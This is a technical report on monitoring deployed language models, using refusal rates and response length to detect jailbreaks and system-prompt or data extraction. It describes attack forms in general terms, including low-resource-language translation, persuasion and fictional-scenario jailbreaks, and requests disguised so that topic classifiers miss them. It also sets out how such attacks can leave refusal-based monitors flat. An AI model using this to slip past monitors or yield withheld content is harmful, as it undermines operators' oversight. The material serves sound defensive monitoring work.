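# Refusal Rates and Response Length as Signs of Jailbreaks and Data Extraction in Deployed Language Models

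## The two signals and what they are supposed to show

A language model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines, and its response length is the amount of text it sends back. Companies that run chatbots or other language model products can compute both from records they already keep, and security guides often advise them to watch both for signs of attack. According to these guides, a sudden fall in the refusal rate suggests that somebody has found a way around the model's restrictions, and a sudden jump in response length suggests either the same thing or that confidential text is leaving the system.

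### What an operator can log

If a shop puts an assistant on its website, the shop is the operator, meaning that it runs the assistant, whether or not it built the model. Typically it rents the model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and its software sends each request to the provider and gets a response back. Before the customer's message, the operator adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer normally never sees. It often also includes documents that its software has looked up for that request. The model processes all of this text as tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers count tokens because they charge by the token.

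The fields worth logging are fairly uniform. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for software logs, includes the model the operator requested, the model that answered, the number of input and output tokens, the reason the model stopped writing and, where one exists, a conversation identifier. Both model fields are useful because a request for "gpt-4" may be answered by a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613", and anyone comparing this week with last week needs to know which version replied. The format is still in development, and OpenTelemetry has since moved these fields to a separate repository, so their names may change.

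The last two fields in the record are the time and the account. *Creating Custom Dashboards for GenAI Telemetry*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives a sample query that reads the time, the model, both token counts and the caller's identity from the request logs to find callers that send long prompts and get short answers. These callers are services or roles within the operator's own systems, so an operator that wants figures per customer has to attach the customer's account number itself.

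The stop reason is the one field that can record a refusal directly. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, every successful response from the company's Claude models carries a stop reason, and "refusal" is one of the possible values. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* ties that value to separate classifiers, programs that check the text while the model is still writing and cut it off if it seems to break policy. A refusal comes with a category and an explanation. It also comes with token counts, so the length of a blocked response can still be measured. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that the operator pays for whatever the model wrote before the cut.

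A refusal that the model writes itself is harder to log. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is ordinary text and may carry the same stop reason as any other finished reply, so a person or a program has to read it to recognize it as a refusal.

OpenTelemetry treats prompts, responses and system instructions as sensitive and records none of them by default. Operators can turn recording on, or store the text elsewhere under stricter access rules and keep only a reference to it in the log.

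### Refusals, jailbreaks and data extraction

A refusal, then, is a response in which the system declines the request, whether the model writes the refusal or a separate filter blocks the exchange. The filter's stop is a provider-side block. The refusal rate is a simple fraction:

refusal rate = refusals ÷ all requests

The refusal rate is the number of requests a model refuses divided by the number it receives. Both counts must cover the same period and the same segment, which is a slice of traffic the operator measures separately, such as one model version, language or account. If a shop's assistant receives 10,000 requests on a Tuesday and refuses 300, its refusal rate for that day is 3%. Response length is the number of tokens in the visible response. Some models also produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and the operator needs to count those separately.

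Neither refusal rate nor response length means much without a baseline, which is the level and spread the operator expects when nothing is wrong. A refusal rate of 3% is unremarkable if the rate normally ranges from 2% to 4%, but alarming if it normally stays close to 8%.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give content it was trained to withhold. It succeeds only if the response contains that content. A response that goes off topic, or that agrees to help but then offers nothing useful, is neither a refusal nor a successful jailbreak.

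Data extraction means getting a system to reveal passages from its training data, its system prompt, retrieved documents, or other users' data. Sobolik (2024), in *Best practices for monitoring LLM prompt injection attacks to protect sensitive data*, describes one common form, in which an attacker sends a series of prompts to make the model repeat its system prompt. Sobolik points out that in a customer-service chatbot, the application may have added a customer's account details to the system prompt, so the attack could expose them.

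The security literature also uses a related term, prompt injection, for input that hijacks the application around the model, for instance by making it call a tool it shouldn't. Usage varies. Sobolik counts jailbreaking as a direct form of prompt injection, while *LLM Jailbreak Detection*, a guide from LLM Armor, a company that makes a source-code scanner, treats prompt injection as an attack on the application and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's safety training.

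### The advice

LLM Armor gives one of the strongest versions of the advice on refusals, calling a sudden drop in the refusal rate of a user or session "a reliable signal that a jailbreak attempt may be succeeding". Its example is a user who goes from 10 refusals in 100 requests to none in 50. This compares the user with their own past, but the guide's sample code applies the same threshold to everyone. It raises an alert when a session has at least 20 requests within five minutes and less than 5% of them are refused. A customer who sends 20 innocent questions in that time, and has none refused, would therefore trigger an alert.

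The first recommendation in NHIMG's guide *What signals show that an LLM may be leaking sensitive data?* is "Watch for abnormal response length." This refers to replies that copy out source documents instead of summarising them. NHIMG, a publisher that specialises in the security of software accounts and other non-human identities, tells operators to establish the normal distribution of response length and refusal rates for each model, use case and class of prompt. An ApX course text also lists significant changes in output length against a baseline among the anomalies to look for.

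These guides are evidence that people give the advice, but not that it works. Neither LLM Armor nor NHIMG reports how often its signal accompanied a real attack, how often it appeared without one, or how many attacks it missed.

Still, there is a decent case for the advice, starting with how easy the signals are to collect. *VerbosityGuard*, a paper on using length to screen for jailbreaks, describes the token count as a "signal already available in every API response" (an API is the interface through which an operator's software calls the model). AWS already charts token counts by model on its standard dashboards. The refusal rate is nearly as easy to collect where a filter flags what it blocks, but refusals in the model's own words take extra reading to identify.

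Monitoring refusal rates and response length also requires no list of known attacks. Such lists go out of date. LLM Armor counts more than 50 documented variations of a single role-play jailbreak by mid-2023, and a filter that matches phrases misses the same request in another language or encoding. A monitor that checks the model's outputs doesn't need to recognise the attack prompt, so in principle it could catch a new attack on the day it is invented.

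An operator can record both signals without storing conversations. Software can label each response as a refusal or not as soon as it appears, save the label and the token count, and discard the text. A hospital or bank that would never accept a permanent archive of chats might accept this. The drawback is that when an alert fires, nobody can read the exchange that caused it.

Some defenders treat refusals, rather than a fall in refusals, as the warning sign. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), written by an expert panel at a software security non-profit, treats bursts of blocked responses as a possible sign of prompt injection. One of its sample rules raises an alert when a single internet address fails more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. Tenable (2026), a security company, sells a detector that treats refusals as early warnings of an attack, reasoning that a determined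 user who is refused will rephrase and try again. It calls the signal "high-fidelity" but publishes no error rates.

The two readings are compatible, because failed attempts produce refusals and successful ones replace refusals with answers. But an operator who accepts both has to treat either a rise or a fall in the refusal rate as suspicious, and an attacker who fails several times before succeeding pushes the rate in both directions.

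### What NIST found about monitoring in general

There is no settled standard for this kind of monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They began with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff, outside specialists and members of NIST's AI Consortium, and then widened their reading to 87 papers with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The report gives attendance as over 250, although the three head counts it lists (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. It is a careful record of what practitioners and researchers found difficult in mid-2025, and does not include tests of any monitoring method.

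Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are. They do not name refusal rate or response length in any of them. OWASP lists response length under "model health", beside accuracy and delay, so treating it as a sign of intrusion requires further argument.

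Several of the gaps that Rao and colleagues record apply to the two signals. Workshop attendees complained, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They asked whether anyone had established baselines, and called for thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. They had system performance in mind, but attack alerts need such thresholds too. Both attendees and researchers found it hard to detect drift, the gradual change in a system or in its users' requests, which moves a baseline even when there is no attacker. Ground truth, here a reliable record of which past exchanges were attacks, often arrives late, costs a lot or does not exist. Without it, an operator cannot tell how often its alerts are correct.

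Other complaints were practical. Systems spread across many machines scatter their logs, so the numerator and denominator of even a simple rate may come from different places. One attendee thought operators should make more use of the telemetry they already collect, which favours signals that are easy to compute, like these two. Another found it unclear what anyone should do after detecting an anomaly. The survey also cites a warning from Chan and colleagues that timestamps and details of activity can help a third party identify users, so a log without text is not necessarily anonymous.

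Attendees also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get instead of where there is a theoretical reason to look. The worry is fair here because token counts are about the easiest data for an operator to get.

### From attack to alert

The practitioner guides move from attack to alarm in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument about jailbreaks has six steps:

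1. Somebody asks for content that the system would normally refuse to give, and wraps the request in a jailbreak.
2. The jailbreak works, so the system gives an answer where it would have given a refusal.
3. Refusals now make up a smaller share of all requests, so the refusal rate falls.
4. The answer is longer than the refusal would have been, so response length rises.
5. The fall or the rise is large enough to stand out from the baseline.
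6. Nothing harmless explains it.

The strongest signal of a jailbreak is a model answering a prompt it would normally refuse, since this is close to the definition of a jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses this signal to build a detector, which identifies a jailbreak by its ability to make a model respond to prompts already known to be harmful.

Treating a fall in the refusal rate as a sign of jailbreaks requires more assumptions. In the earlier example, the shop's system refused 300 of 10,000 requests. If jailbreaks turn 50 of those refusals into answers, the rate drops from 3% to 2.5%, as the advice predicts. But this assumes that the 50 requests were already part of normal traffic and that the system used to refuse them. A new attacker removes no refusals from the usual count.

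The expected rise in length depends on refusals being short and harmful answers being long. A two-sentence apology and a page of instructions fit this pattern, but a refusal that includes a long explanation and three alternatives does not. Length has the practical advantage that it can be measured without counting refusals, since different counting methods can classify the same response differently.

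Whether a change in refusal rate or response length stands out depends heavily on which segment of traffic is measured. Fifty altered responses might make up most of one account's record but be too few to notice in the total for a large service. A model update can also change both signals overnight and trigger an alert when there is no attack.

For data extraction the argument is shorter:

1. Somebody gets the system to reproduce text that it holds.
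2. That text is longer than the assistant's usual reply.
3. Response length therefore rises visibly above its baseline.
4. Nothing harmless explains the rise.

Data extraction may not change the refusal rate at all. NHIMG warns that a model may refuse blunt requests for confidential material and still leak it through a summary or a translation. Detection then depends on the leaked text being long enough to make the response unusually long. A contract or a full system prompt would probably be long enough, but a password would not, and it may be more valuable to steal.

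## How to count refusals

Two operators with identical traffic can report very different refusal rates. A system can refuse a request at three points, and an operator who monitors only one misses refusals at the other two. The software that labels responses also makes mistakes, and when refusals are rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the count.

### Three places where a system can refuse

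The provider may run an input classifier, which can stop a request before or while the model writes its response. If the classifier lets the request through, the model may write a refusal itself. Some providers also run an output filter, which can withhold a finished response.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured how often each of these happens. Jordan sent 7,664 test prompts, most of them harmless, once each to six commercial models, and used the returned stop reasons and error codes to tell the layers apart. Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 790 prompts in writing, and the input classifier stopped another 794, so about half of the refusals didn't come from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks, the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. Output filters acted four times across all six models.

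Leaving out classifier blocks can change how a model compares with others. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,319 prompts that seem dangerous but are safe to answer. Opus 5 refused 6.2% of them in writing, the lowest share of the six models, but its classifier blocked a further 17.4%, and the total of 23.6% is the third highest. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% in writing. Opus 5 refused only 59.7% in writing, but its classifier had already stopped another 34.6%.

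An operator watching for attacks needs a separate counter for each layer because the layers can change independently. If the provider tightens its classifier, the classifier may start to block requests that the model would have refused anyway. Written refusals then fall, and an operator who counts only those sees the drop that security guides treat as a sign of a jailbreak. An operator who counts only the total can miss a change in the model, because the total might not move if the model starts answering requests it used to refuse while the classifier blocks more requests of another kind.

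The refusal rate also depends on the denominator. Opus 5's 790 written refusals are 10.3% of all the prompts Jordan sent, but 11.5% of the 6,870 that the classifier let through. If the classifier's blocks are counted as refusals, the rate is 20.7% of all prompts.

Researchers handle blocks differently. Jordan logs them separately. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) counts them as refusals, along with empty responses. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), filters blocked 2% of requests, and the analysis excludes them. Each approach can be reasonable, but the resulting rates aren't comparable.

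Empty responses are best counted separately from refusals. An empty response may come from a filter, or from a model that spent its whole token limit on hidden reasoning. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini needed a limit of about 2,048 tokens before it returned any visible text. If an operator counts empty responses as refusals, lowering the token limit could therefore sharply raise the measured refusal rate.

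### Three ways to label a written refusal

The cheapest way to find written refusals is phrase matching, which searches each response for expressions such as "I can't help with that". Helm and colleagues used a list of 30 phrases to label about 215,000 responses instantly and for free. For comparison, they also ran a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, but only on 38,947 of those responses because of the cost. The two methods ranked 79 models by their vulnerability to jailbreaks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order). However, they gave different levels of vulnerability, and an operator who follows one system over time needs the level rather than the ranking.

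Phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals. Across Jordan's whole test, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judge models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers the question. For Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to refuse in conversational language that the phrase list doesn't cover. By phrase matching, GPT-5 mini refuses almost five times as often as Opus 5. Using the judges' labels and adding the blocks gives almost the same rate for both models, 20.9% for GPT-5 mini and 20.7% for Opus 5.

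Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%. Counts based on "I'm sorry" would have missed more refusals with each new model, and so would have shown a long decline that never took place.

The second method uses a classifier trained to label refusals. WildGuard is a well-known example. An operator can run one on its own machines and pay only for computing time. Two papers have compared both phrase matching and a trained classifier with human labels. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used responses to XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used 50 responses to harmful instructions.

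| Paper | Phrase matching agrees with humans | Trained classifier agrees with humans |
|---|---|---|
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% | 96.3% (WildGuard) |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 68% | 86% (Llama Guard) |

The classifier outperformed phrase matching in both tests. In the test on harmful instructions, phrase matching missed almost two-thirds of the refusals. People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. On XSTest, WildGuard agreed with each human annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, so a classifier has little room to do better.

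Phrase matching still has advantages. It gives the same result every time, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrase matching came close to the judgments of three hired annotators on XSTest and a similar test set. The same paper warns against counting refusals with a classifier built for a different task. Llama Guard judges whether content is harmful, not whether a response is a refusal, and on fine-tuned models it usually counted fewer refusals of harmless requests than phrase matching did. Phrase matching can also raise very few false alarms in a narrow setting. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports only four false detections in an audit of 4,500 outputs, although the project has since replaced its phrase list with a method that uses a language model.

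The third method is a judge model, a general-purpose language model that labels each response according to written instructions. It handles unusual cases best, because the operator can add a rule for each one, but it is the most expensive method to run at scale. Jordan used two judges from companies that had not made the model being tested, and counted a refusal only when both agreed. One author then labelled 100 responses by hand, most of them chosen because they were hard. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and with the human on 81 of the 89. In seven of the eight errors, the judges labelled a response as a refusal or a partial answer where the human saw an answer.

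*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) took the opposite approach. It asked one judge twice and counted a refusal if either reply was "yes". That works well when the goal is to remove every refusal from a dataset. Jordan's rule is safer for monitoring ordinary traffic, because when refusals are rare, responses wrongly counted as refusals can easily outnumber the real ones.

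Judge models sometimes refuse to classify a response. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge refused to classify 0.5% of responses because of their content. These few responses are probably among the most important for detecting jailbreaks, so the operator should log them as unlabelled and have a person review them.

Combining a classifier with a judge model can save money, depending on which responses the judge reads. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) runs a small rejection classifier first and sends whatever it does not flag to a judge model. This catches refusals the classifier missed, but in a system that refuses 3% of requests, the judge would still read about 97% of the traffic. An operator on a budget would do better to send the judge everything the classifier flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

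Agreement percentages can also mislead when refusals are rare. If a system refuses 3% of requests, a program that never reports a refusal is right 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In one set of 36 conversations in Jordan's data, two judges agreed 86.1% of the time on whether the model had complied, but kappa was only 0.21. On XSTest, WildGuard's kappa against the human labels was 0.93, and phrase matching's was 0.80.

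### Responses that are hard to label

Most disagreements come from partial answers. Suppose a user asks for a harmful document and the model discusses the topic without the details that would make the document usable. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tells its judge to label this a refusal, while under Jordan's instructions it would be a partial answer. Li and colleagues reserve their partial-answer category for responses that deliver a recognisable part of what the user asked for. They count a response that supplies something safer instead as non-compliance, and 39% of the refusals in their study included such an alternative. An operator should give partial answers their own label, especially as newer training methods encourage models to give them in place of refusals. The operator can merge this label with another later, but splitting a combined label would mean rereading the responses.

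A response may begin "I can't provide that" and then provide it, or promise to help and then deliver nothing. Jordan labels the content the user actually received rather than what the model said it would do, and so do Li and colleagues. The labeller must therefore read the whole response. A judge that sees only the first few lines, to save money, will make the same mistake as a phrase list. If a classifier cuts off a response partway through, the operator should log a provider-side block but also keep the token count, since the user may already have received part of an answer.

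A phrase list also counts capability refusals, such as "I cannot open links," but these describe something the model can't do, which no jailbreak would change. Only 1% of refusals in Li and colleagues' study were of this kind, but all their prompts were harmful. The share could be much higher in ordinary traffic, because customers often ask an assistant to open a file or check an order it can't access. If capability refusals are included in the count, connecting the assistant to the order system will lower the refusal rate, and the drop will look like an attack.

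A clarifying question such as "Please provide the text you would like me to classify" is neither an answer nor a refusal, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* labels it ambiguous. Requests with false premises are harder to label. If someone asks what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer and the model replies that none does, Jordan counts the reply as an answer, because the user asked for information and got it. If someone asks for an article promoting the cure and the model only corrects the claim, Jordan counts the reply as a refusal.

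An English phrase list finds almost no refusals in Turkish or Korean, so a system that refuses as often in Korean as in English will appear to refuse far less in Korean. If the share of Korean customers grows, the measured overall rate falls even though the system refuses as often as before. Translating responses before labelling them helps, as does using a judge that can read the language, but good accuracy in English doesn't guarantee good accuracy in other languages, so the operator has to check each major language separately.

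### Why the absence of a refusal is not a successful jailbreak

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far apart "did not refuse" and "delivered the withheld content" can be. They tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. They then judged success in three ways:

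- Phrase matching counted a success if a response contained none of the listed refusal phrases.
- A trained classifier gave each response a risk score and counted anything above 0.5.
- A judge model, Qwen3-30B, decided whether the response was a refusal and rated how specific and how convincing it was.

The judge's ratings feed into a formula from StrongREJECT, an earlier set of scoring instructions:

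score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. A refusal always scores 0. A response with ratings of 3 and 3 scores 0.5, which does not count as a success because the study required a score above 0.5.

The largest gap came from attacks that translated the request into a less widely spoken language. Phrase matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. The trained classifier counted 94, and the judge counted 4, or 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model seems to have treated the request as a translation exercise. Such a response contains no refusal phrase and no harmful help. The scoring rules widened the gap, because each request had four chances, one per language, and phrase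 matching counted a success if any one response contained no listed phrase.

Phrase matching can also count fewer successes than the judge. For attacks that rely on persuasion, it counted success on 92% of requests to Vicuna, while the judge counted 100%. A response can include a refusal phrase and still contain the forbidden content. The trained classifier counted no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, where the judge counted 56 in 150. The classifier either missed successes or applied a different standard for success.

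Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, so phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%. The judge gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the other responses were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

The study has considerable limits, which the researchers state openly. Three small models and 50 requests can't establish how a deployed commercial system would behave. Nobody had independently checked the judge's accuracy on this task, and some of the attacks used the same judge model to write or select their prompts. The researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment, and they claim no statistical significance. They also point out that disagreement between two labelling methods doesn't alone show which one is wrong. The 2.7% is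 therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the attack works. But phrase matching did count the translated requests as successful jailbreaks, which they plainly are not.

A model that doesn't refuse a request may also be unable to carry it out. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 631 requests to design toxic proteins. Ten models refused none of the requests, but the share of their responses that passed computer screening as a plausible toxin ranged from 0% to 24.4%.

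An operator needs one label for refusals and another for successful jailbreaks, and shouldn't use the instructions for one to measure the other. The StrongREJECT instructions tell the judge to treat an irrelevant response as a refusal, which makes sense when the aim is to find harmful answers. If an operator used them to count refusals, every off-topic response would raise the refusal rate.

### How labelling errors distort the rate

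Two numbers describe a labeller's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it catches, and specificity is the share of all other responses that it correctly leaves alone. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for how such errors affect a measured rate of attack success, and the same formula works for refusals:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

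If a system refuses 2% of requests, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would measure a refusal rate of 3.8%, almost twice the true one. Of 10,000 responses, 200 are real refusals, and the labeller catches 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800, which is 196. That makes 376 counted refusals, just over half of them false.

Now suppose the true rate falls by 0.5 points, to 1.5%. The labeller catches 135 of the 150 real refusals and wrongly flags 197 other responses, so it counts 332 refusals in total. The measured rate has fallen by 0.44 points instead of 0.5. In general, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 0.88.

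A quarter of the real refusals have disappeared, but the measured count has dropped by only 12%, so an alert set for a 20% fall would not go off. The measured drop is smaller because the count also includes false refusals, whose number the attack doesn't change. With perfect specificity, the measured count would fall by the full quarter even if the labeller missed many refusals, provided that it kept missing the same share.

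The accuracy figures in *Beyond a Single Direction* show how much the measured refusal rate depends on the labeller. The paper's phrase list caught 36% of refusals and made no false detections, while Llama Guard had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 88%. For a true rate of 2%, the formula gives a measured rate of 0.7% with the phrase list and 13.4% with Llama Guard, even though Llama Guard was more accurate in the test. These rates are only illustrative because the test had just 50 responses, all to harmful instructions. Specificity may well be higher in everyday traffic, where a response such as a recipe or a delivery date is harder to mistake for a refusal.

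An operator that knows its labeller's accuracy can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, this turns 3.76% back into 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the operator believes specificity is 99% when it is really 98%, the corrected rate is 3.1%.

The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If refusals change in style and sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%, the measured rate falls from 3.8% to 3.2% even though the true rate stays at 2%. Losing a quarter of all real refusals would lower the measured rate by less.

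### A counting procedure

1. **Record the layer first.** Use the stop reason or error code to mark input blocks and output-filter stops, and send only the text that the model wrote to the labeller. Keep empty responses and failed calls in a separate count.

2. **Fix the labels.** A workable set is full answer, partial answer, refusal, capability refusal, clarifying question and other, where "other" covers off-topic and incoherent text. The headline refusal rate is then blocks, output-filter stops and written refusals divided by all requests, with each part also shown separately. Capability refusals stay out of the headline figure.

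3. **Write down the rules and test them on people.** Li and colleagues went through three rounds of 20 to 25 examples, discussing disagreements and revising the rules after each. Two of them then labelled 100 responses independently and agreed on every one as to whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all. Their judge model, working from the same rules, matched the final human labels on 95 of the 100. Coders who helped to write the rules have an advantage, so an operator should expect somewhat less.

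4. **Check a sample by hand.** The sample should come from the operator's own traffic, because accuracy on a public test set may not carry over. A random sample of 500 responses gives a fair estimate of specificity, to within about 1.2 points either way if the true figure is 98%. But at a refusal rate of 2% it contains only about ten refusals, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. The operator should therefore add extra responses from groups where refusals are likely, such as short replies on restricted topics, and note what share of each group it drew so that it can weight the results. Each major language needs its own check.

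5. **Freeze the judge.** This means keeping the exact model version, the instructions, the settings and the code that turns the judge's output into a label. The operator should choose a dated version where the provider offers one. It should also keep the hand-checked responses under restricted access, even if it deletes all other text, and run the judge on them regularly. If the labels change while the responses haven't, the judge has changed.

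6. **Overlap the old judge and the new one.** Providers retire models, so no version lasts forever. Before switching, the operator should have both judges label the same saved responses, compare each with the human labels, and mark the date of the change on the chart.

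## What a jailbreak does to the refusal rate

A service's overall refusal rate combines two groups of requests. A small group asks for content that the system is supposed to withhold, and the system refuses most of these. Nearly all other requests are allowed, but the system refuses a few of them too, often by mistake. A jailbreak lowers the refusal rate for the first group, so its effect on the overall rate depends on how large that group is. A jailbreak that becomes popular also makes the group larger, which tends to raise the overall rate.

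### The rate as a weighted sum

Let *a* be the share of requests that are harmful, *q* the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and *b* the share of all other requests that it refuses. The overall refusal rate R is then

R = (1 − a)b + aq

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 500 (0.5%) are harmful. It refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the others. That makes 450 and 1,990 refusals, or 2,440 in total, so the refusal rate R is 2.44%. The service answers the remaining 50 harmful requests.

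Now a jailbreak appears, and the system refuses only 40% of harmful requests. Refusals of harmful requests fall from 450 to 200 a day, which lowers R to 2.19%. The system now answers 300 harmful requests a day, up from 50, though not all of those answers will contain the withheld content.

The refusal rate has fallen, as the security guides predict, but only by a quarter of a point, while the number of harmful requests answered has risen sixfold. The rate couldn't have fallen much further, because even if the system answered every harmful request, the 1,990 other refusals would keep R at 1.99%. A harmless change can easily produce the same fall. If the system became slightly less cautious with ordinary customers and refused 1.75% of their requests instead of 2%, R would also drop by about a quarter of a point. Labelling errors would make the measured fall even smaller.

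Suppose next that news of the jailbreak spreads and the share of requests that are harmful triples to 1.5%. The system still refuses 40% of harmful requests, so it now refuses 600 of them a day, along with 1,970 other requests. R rises to 2.57%, above its level before the jailbreak existed, while the system answers 900 harmful requests a day. An operator watching for a fall in R would see a small rise and might conclude that the system had become stricter.

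This happens because an extra harmful request raises the overall rate whenever *q* is larger than *b*, and even with the jailbreak in circulation, the system refuses harmful requests 20 times as often as ordinary ones. Between the two cases, there is a point where the effects cancel. If the harmful share rises to about 1.16%, R returns to its starting value of 2.44% and the chart would be flat, although the system now answers about 695 harmful requests a day.

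The overall refusal rate is a better sign of a jailbreak on a service where a large share of requests is sensitive. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied 275,635 story requests in *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share. It classed 43.5% of the requests as explicit and found that the models refused about 23% of those and 1.9% of the others. Those figures give an overall refusal rate of about 11%. A jailbreak that halved refusals of explicit prompts would lower it to about 6%, a drop that would be easy to notice. Explicit prompts aren't necessarily harmful, and the models answered most of them, but an operator of a fiction or role-play service still has more reason to watch the overall rate than a bank does.

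### How the rate moves during a campaign

Jailbreaks usually take some trial and error. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to break a model's restrictions. Success rates ranged from 9.4% to 17.2% across families of attack. Many failed attempts end in refusals, so people still looking for a jailbreak tend to push the refusal rate up.

Continuing the invented example, a campaign might look like this:

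| Stage | Harmful share of requests | Share of harmful requests refused | Overall refusal rate | Harmful requests answered per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.5% | 90% | 2.44% | 50 |
| A few people experiment | 0.8% | 90% | 2.70% | 80 |
| A jailbreak works, and they stop retrying | 0.5% | 40% | 2.19% | 300 |
| Newcomers hear of it | 1.5% | 40% | 2.57% | 900 |
| The provider blocks it, but people keep trying | 1.5% | 90% | 3.32% | 150 |

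The refusal rate is highest in the last row, just after the provider has solved most of the problem. It is lowest when the jailbreak works but few people know about it. At the worst stage, with 900 answers a day, the rate is only slightly above normal.

Some evidence supports the later stages. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes how people discover a jailbreak, share it and then adopt it at scale. It builds a timeline of attacks from votes on a website where people exchanged jailbreak prompts. It assumes that novices choose the prompts with the most votes overall and that experienced users choose the ones gaining votes fastest. Novices who behaved like this would often pick older prompts, which providers have had longer to block. However, the daily use is simulated from the votes, so it can't show how often real novices failed.

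*WildChat*, a study of chatbot conversation logs, lists seven jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet, with the number of users and the success rate of each. The most widely used prompt had 531 users and succeeded only 15.83% of the time. The other six had between 45 and 294 users each and succeeded between 38% and 71% of the time. Many people can therefore try a well-known jailbreak and mostly fail. The failure rate isn't a refusal rate, however, because the researchers counted a success only if a toxicity classifier flagged the response, so a harmless answer would also count as a failure.

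The same logs include something like the last stage. In April and May 2023 the classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's messages than of the users'. After June the chatbot's share dropped sharply, which the researchers attribute mainly to an update OpenAI released on 27 June.

A rise in refusals can warn of a jailbreak earlier than a fall can, because people attempting one usually fail before they succeed. In the table, the experimenters raise the refusal rate from 2.44% to 2.70%, while only 30 more harmful requests a day get an answer. An operator that investigates the rise can read the failed attempts before one succeeds. By the time the rate falls, the jailbreak is already in use. Tenable's detector is based on the same reasoning.

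Refusals give no warning if attackers experiment elsewhere. They can test prompts on another service that uses the same model, or copy one that somebody else has tested. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped story prompts into families of near-identical text and found that 83.1% of the first jailbreaks came at the very start of a family. They conclude that jailbreaking is typically "an up-front strategy rather than a reaction to refusal." The figure may overstate how common this is, because they grouped prompts by the wording of their first 300 tokens. If somebody was refused and then put a long jailbreak in front of the same request, the new version could easily have started a new family. Still, many users evidently arrive with a jailbreak ready, and if it works, there are no refusals beforehand.

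### Measuring one topic

To avoid diluting the signal, an operator can measure harmful topics separately. A classifier can sort requests about topics such as weapons or malware into their own segment, and the operator can compute a refusal rate for that segment. In the hypothetical service, the jailbreak then appears as a fall from 90% to 40%. New users no longer hide the fall, because the segment's rate stays at 40% even when the number of harmful requests triples.

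This works only if the classifier recognises the requests, and a jailbreak often disguises them. Suppose that 222 of the 500 harmful requests are plain and 278 are disguised. The system refuses 90% of the plain ones and answers all the disguised ones, which gives the same 200 refusals as before. If the classifier recognises only the plain requests, the segment contains 222 requests and its refusal rate is still 90%. The 278 disguised requests count as ordinary traffic, where they lower a refusal rate of 2% by less than 0.01 percentage points. The only sign of the jailbreak in the segment is that its volume has fallen by more than half, which could also happen on a quiet day.

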